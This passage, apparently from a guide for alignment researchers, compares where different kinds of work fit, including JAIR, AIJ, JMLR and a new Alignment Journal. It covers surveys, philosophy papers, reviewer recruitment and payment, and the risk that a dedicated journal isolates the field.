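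The organisers were cautious about philosophy. When a reader of the launch post asked whether the journal would accept very abstract and speculative philosophy, one of them replied that even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new technical journal. But he also said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and asked for examples of philosophy papers it should publish. The reader suggested Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, but thought his own speculative writing probably couldn't go in a journal.

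The reader worried most that some of the most important questions in alignment still lack clear concepts. A paper that helps form those concepts may not yet make claims precise enough to be wrong. Forums will probably remain the natural place for such work.

### A large survey

The journals treat surveys that review the literature, like García and Fernández's, differently from surveys that question researchers, like Grace's.

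JAIR is the best choice for a long literature review. It requires a survey to contribute an analysis or a new perspective, and often rejects surveys that only summarise earlier papers, including most that come from the background chapter of a thesis. It would probably reject a review that listed 300 papers on reward learning, but one that showed why two groups of methods fail for the same reason would have a much better chance. JAIR's pause on surveys begins on 1 December 2026, so it is best to submit before then.

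AIJ also accepts reviews of research fields, so it is an alternative during the pause. JMLR states in its instructions both that it occasionally publishes surveys by invitation and that it does not currently publish review articles. Either way, an uninvited survey has little chance there now, even though JMLR published García and Fernández's.

A questionnaire fits JAIR's AI and Society track, which covers sociology and has already published two surveys of AI researchers. Grace's latest questionnaire appeared in the survey track instead, although JAIR defines survey articles as tutorials or literature reviews. The choice of track affects the outcome of review because JAIR uses it to find reviewers, and an expert on reward learning may not know much about response rates.

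The Alignment Journal accepts work that brings existing research together only if it offers deep synthesis. It is unlikely to review a questionnaire for now, because its initial scope excludes the social impacts and governance of AI.

### Isolation and standing

The main argument against a separate journal is that it could isolate alignment research. If alignment researchers review one another's work, they may overlook assumptions they all share, and other machine learning researchers may never see the papers. A reader of the launch post complained that it seemed to address LessWrong rather than the wider research community, and cited phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". The organisers answered that this was how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional language.

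To address the larger worry, the Alignment Journal team intends to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, which is partly why it chose a journal over a conference. The team is also developing a tool that uses language models to suggest qualified reviewers who may have no connection to alignment researchers through citations or colleagues. Payment could help persuade experts who doubt that reviewing for a new journal is worth their time.

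But the organisers also plan to announce the papers under review and let researchers volunteer to review them, which will mostly attract people who already follow alignment. They accept that these volunteers will differ from a conference's reviewers, but expect them to be less biased than reviewers suggested by authors. The journal plans to publish reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper, so outsiders will be able to check whether nearly all of them are alignment researchers, which would prove the critics right.

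The Alignment Journal's reputation is harder to plan for. Publication there is archival, so authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. The organisers admit that this may deter researchers who are wary of a new journal. They also worry that other academics could see paying reviewers as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some experts, including most government researchers, cannot accept the payments, so the organisers plan to let them direct the money to a charity.

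The organisers reply that archival publications earn more respect than workshop papers, and they plan to give the best papers awards that outsiders can recognise. They also promise to publish figures on their own performance and to keep accepted papers online if the journal closes. Even so, a hiring committee may not have heard of the journal. A junior researcher could guard against this by publishing a short version of a paper at a conference first, then sending the Alignment Journal an extended version with new results.

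A special track on alignment at JAIR would largely avoid both problems. Guest editors who know the field could choose the reviewers, and the papers would appear in a journal that AAAI already recognises. JAIR probably could not afford to pay the reviewers, and the track would have to follow the journal's editorial charter. Russell, as a former associate editor, could presumably help propose it.
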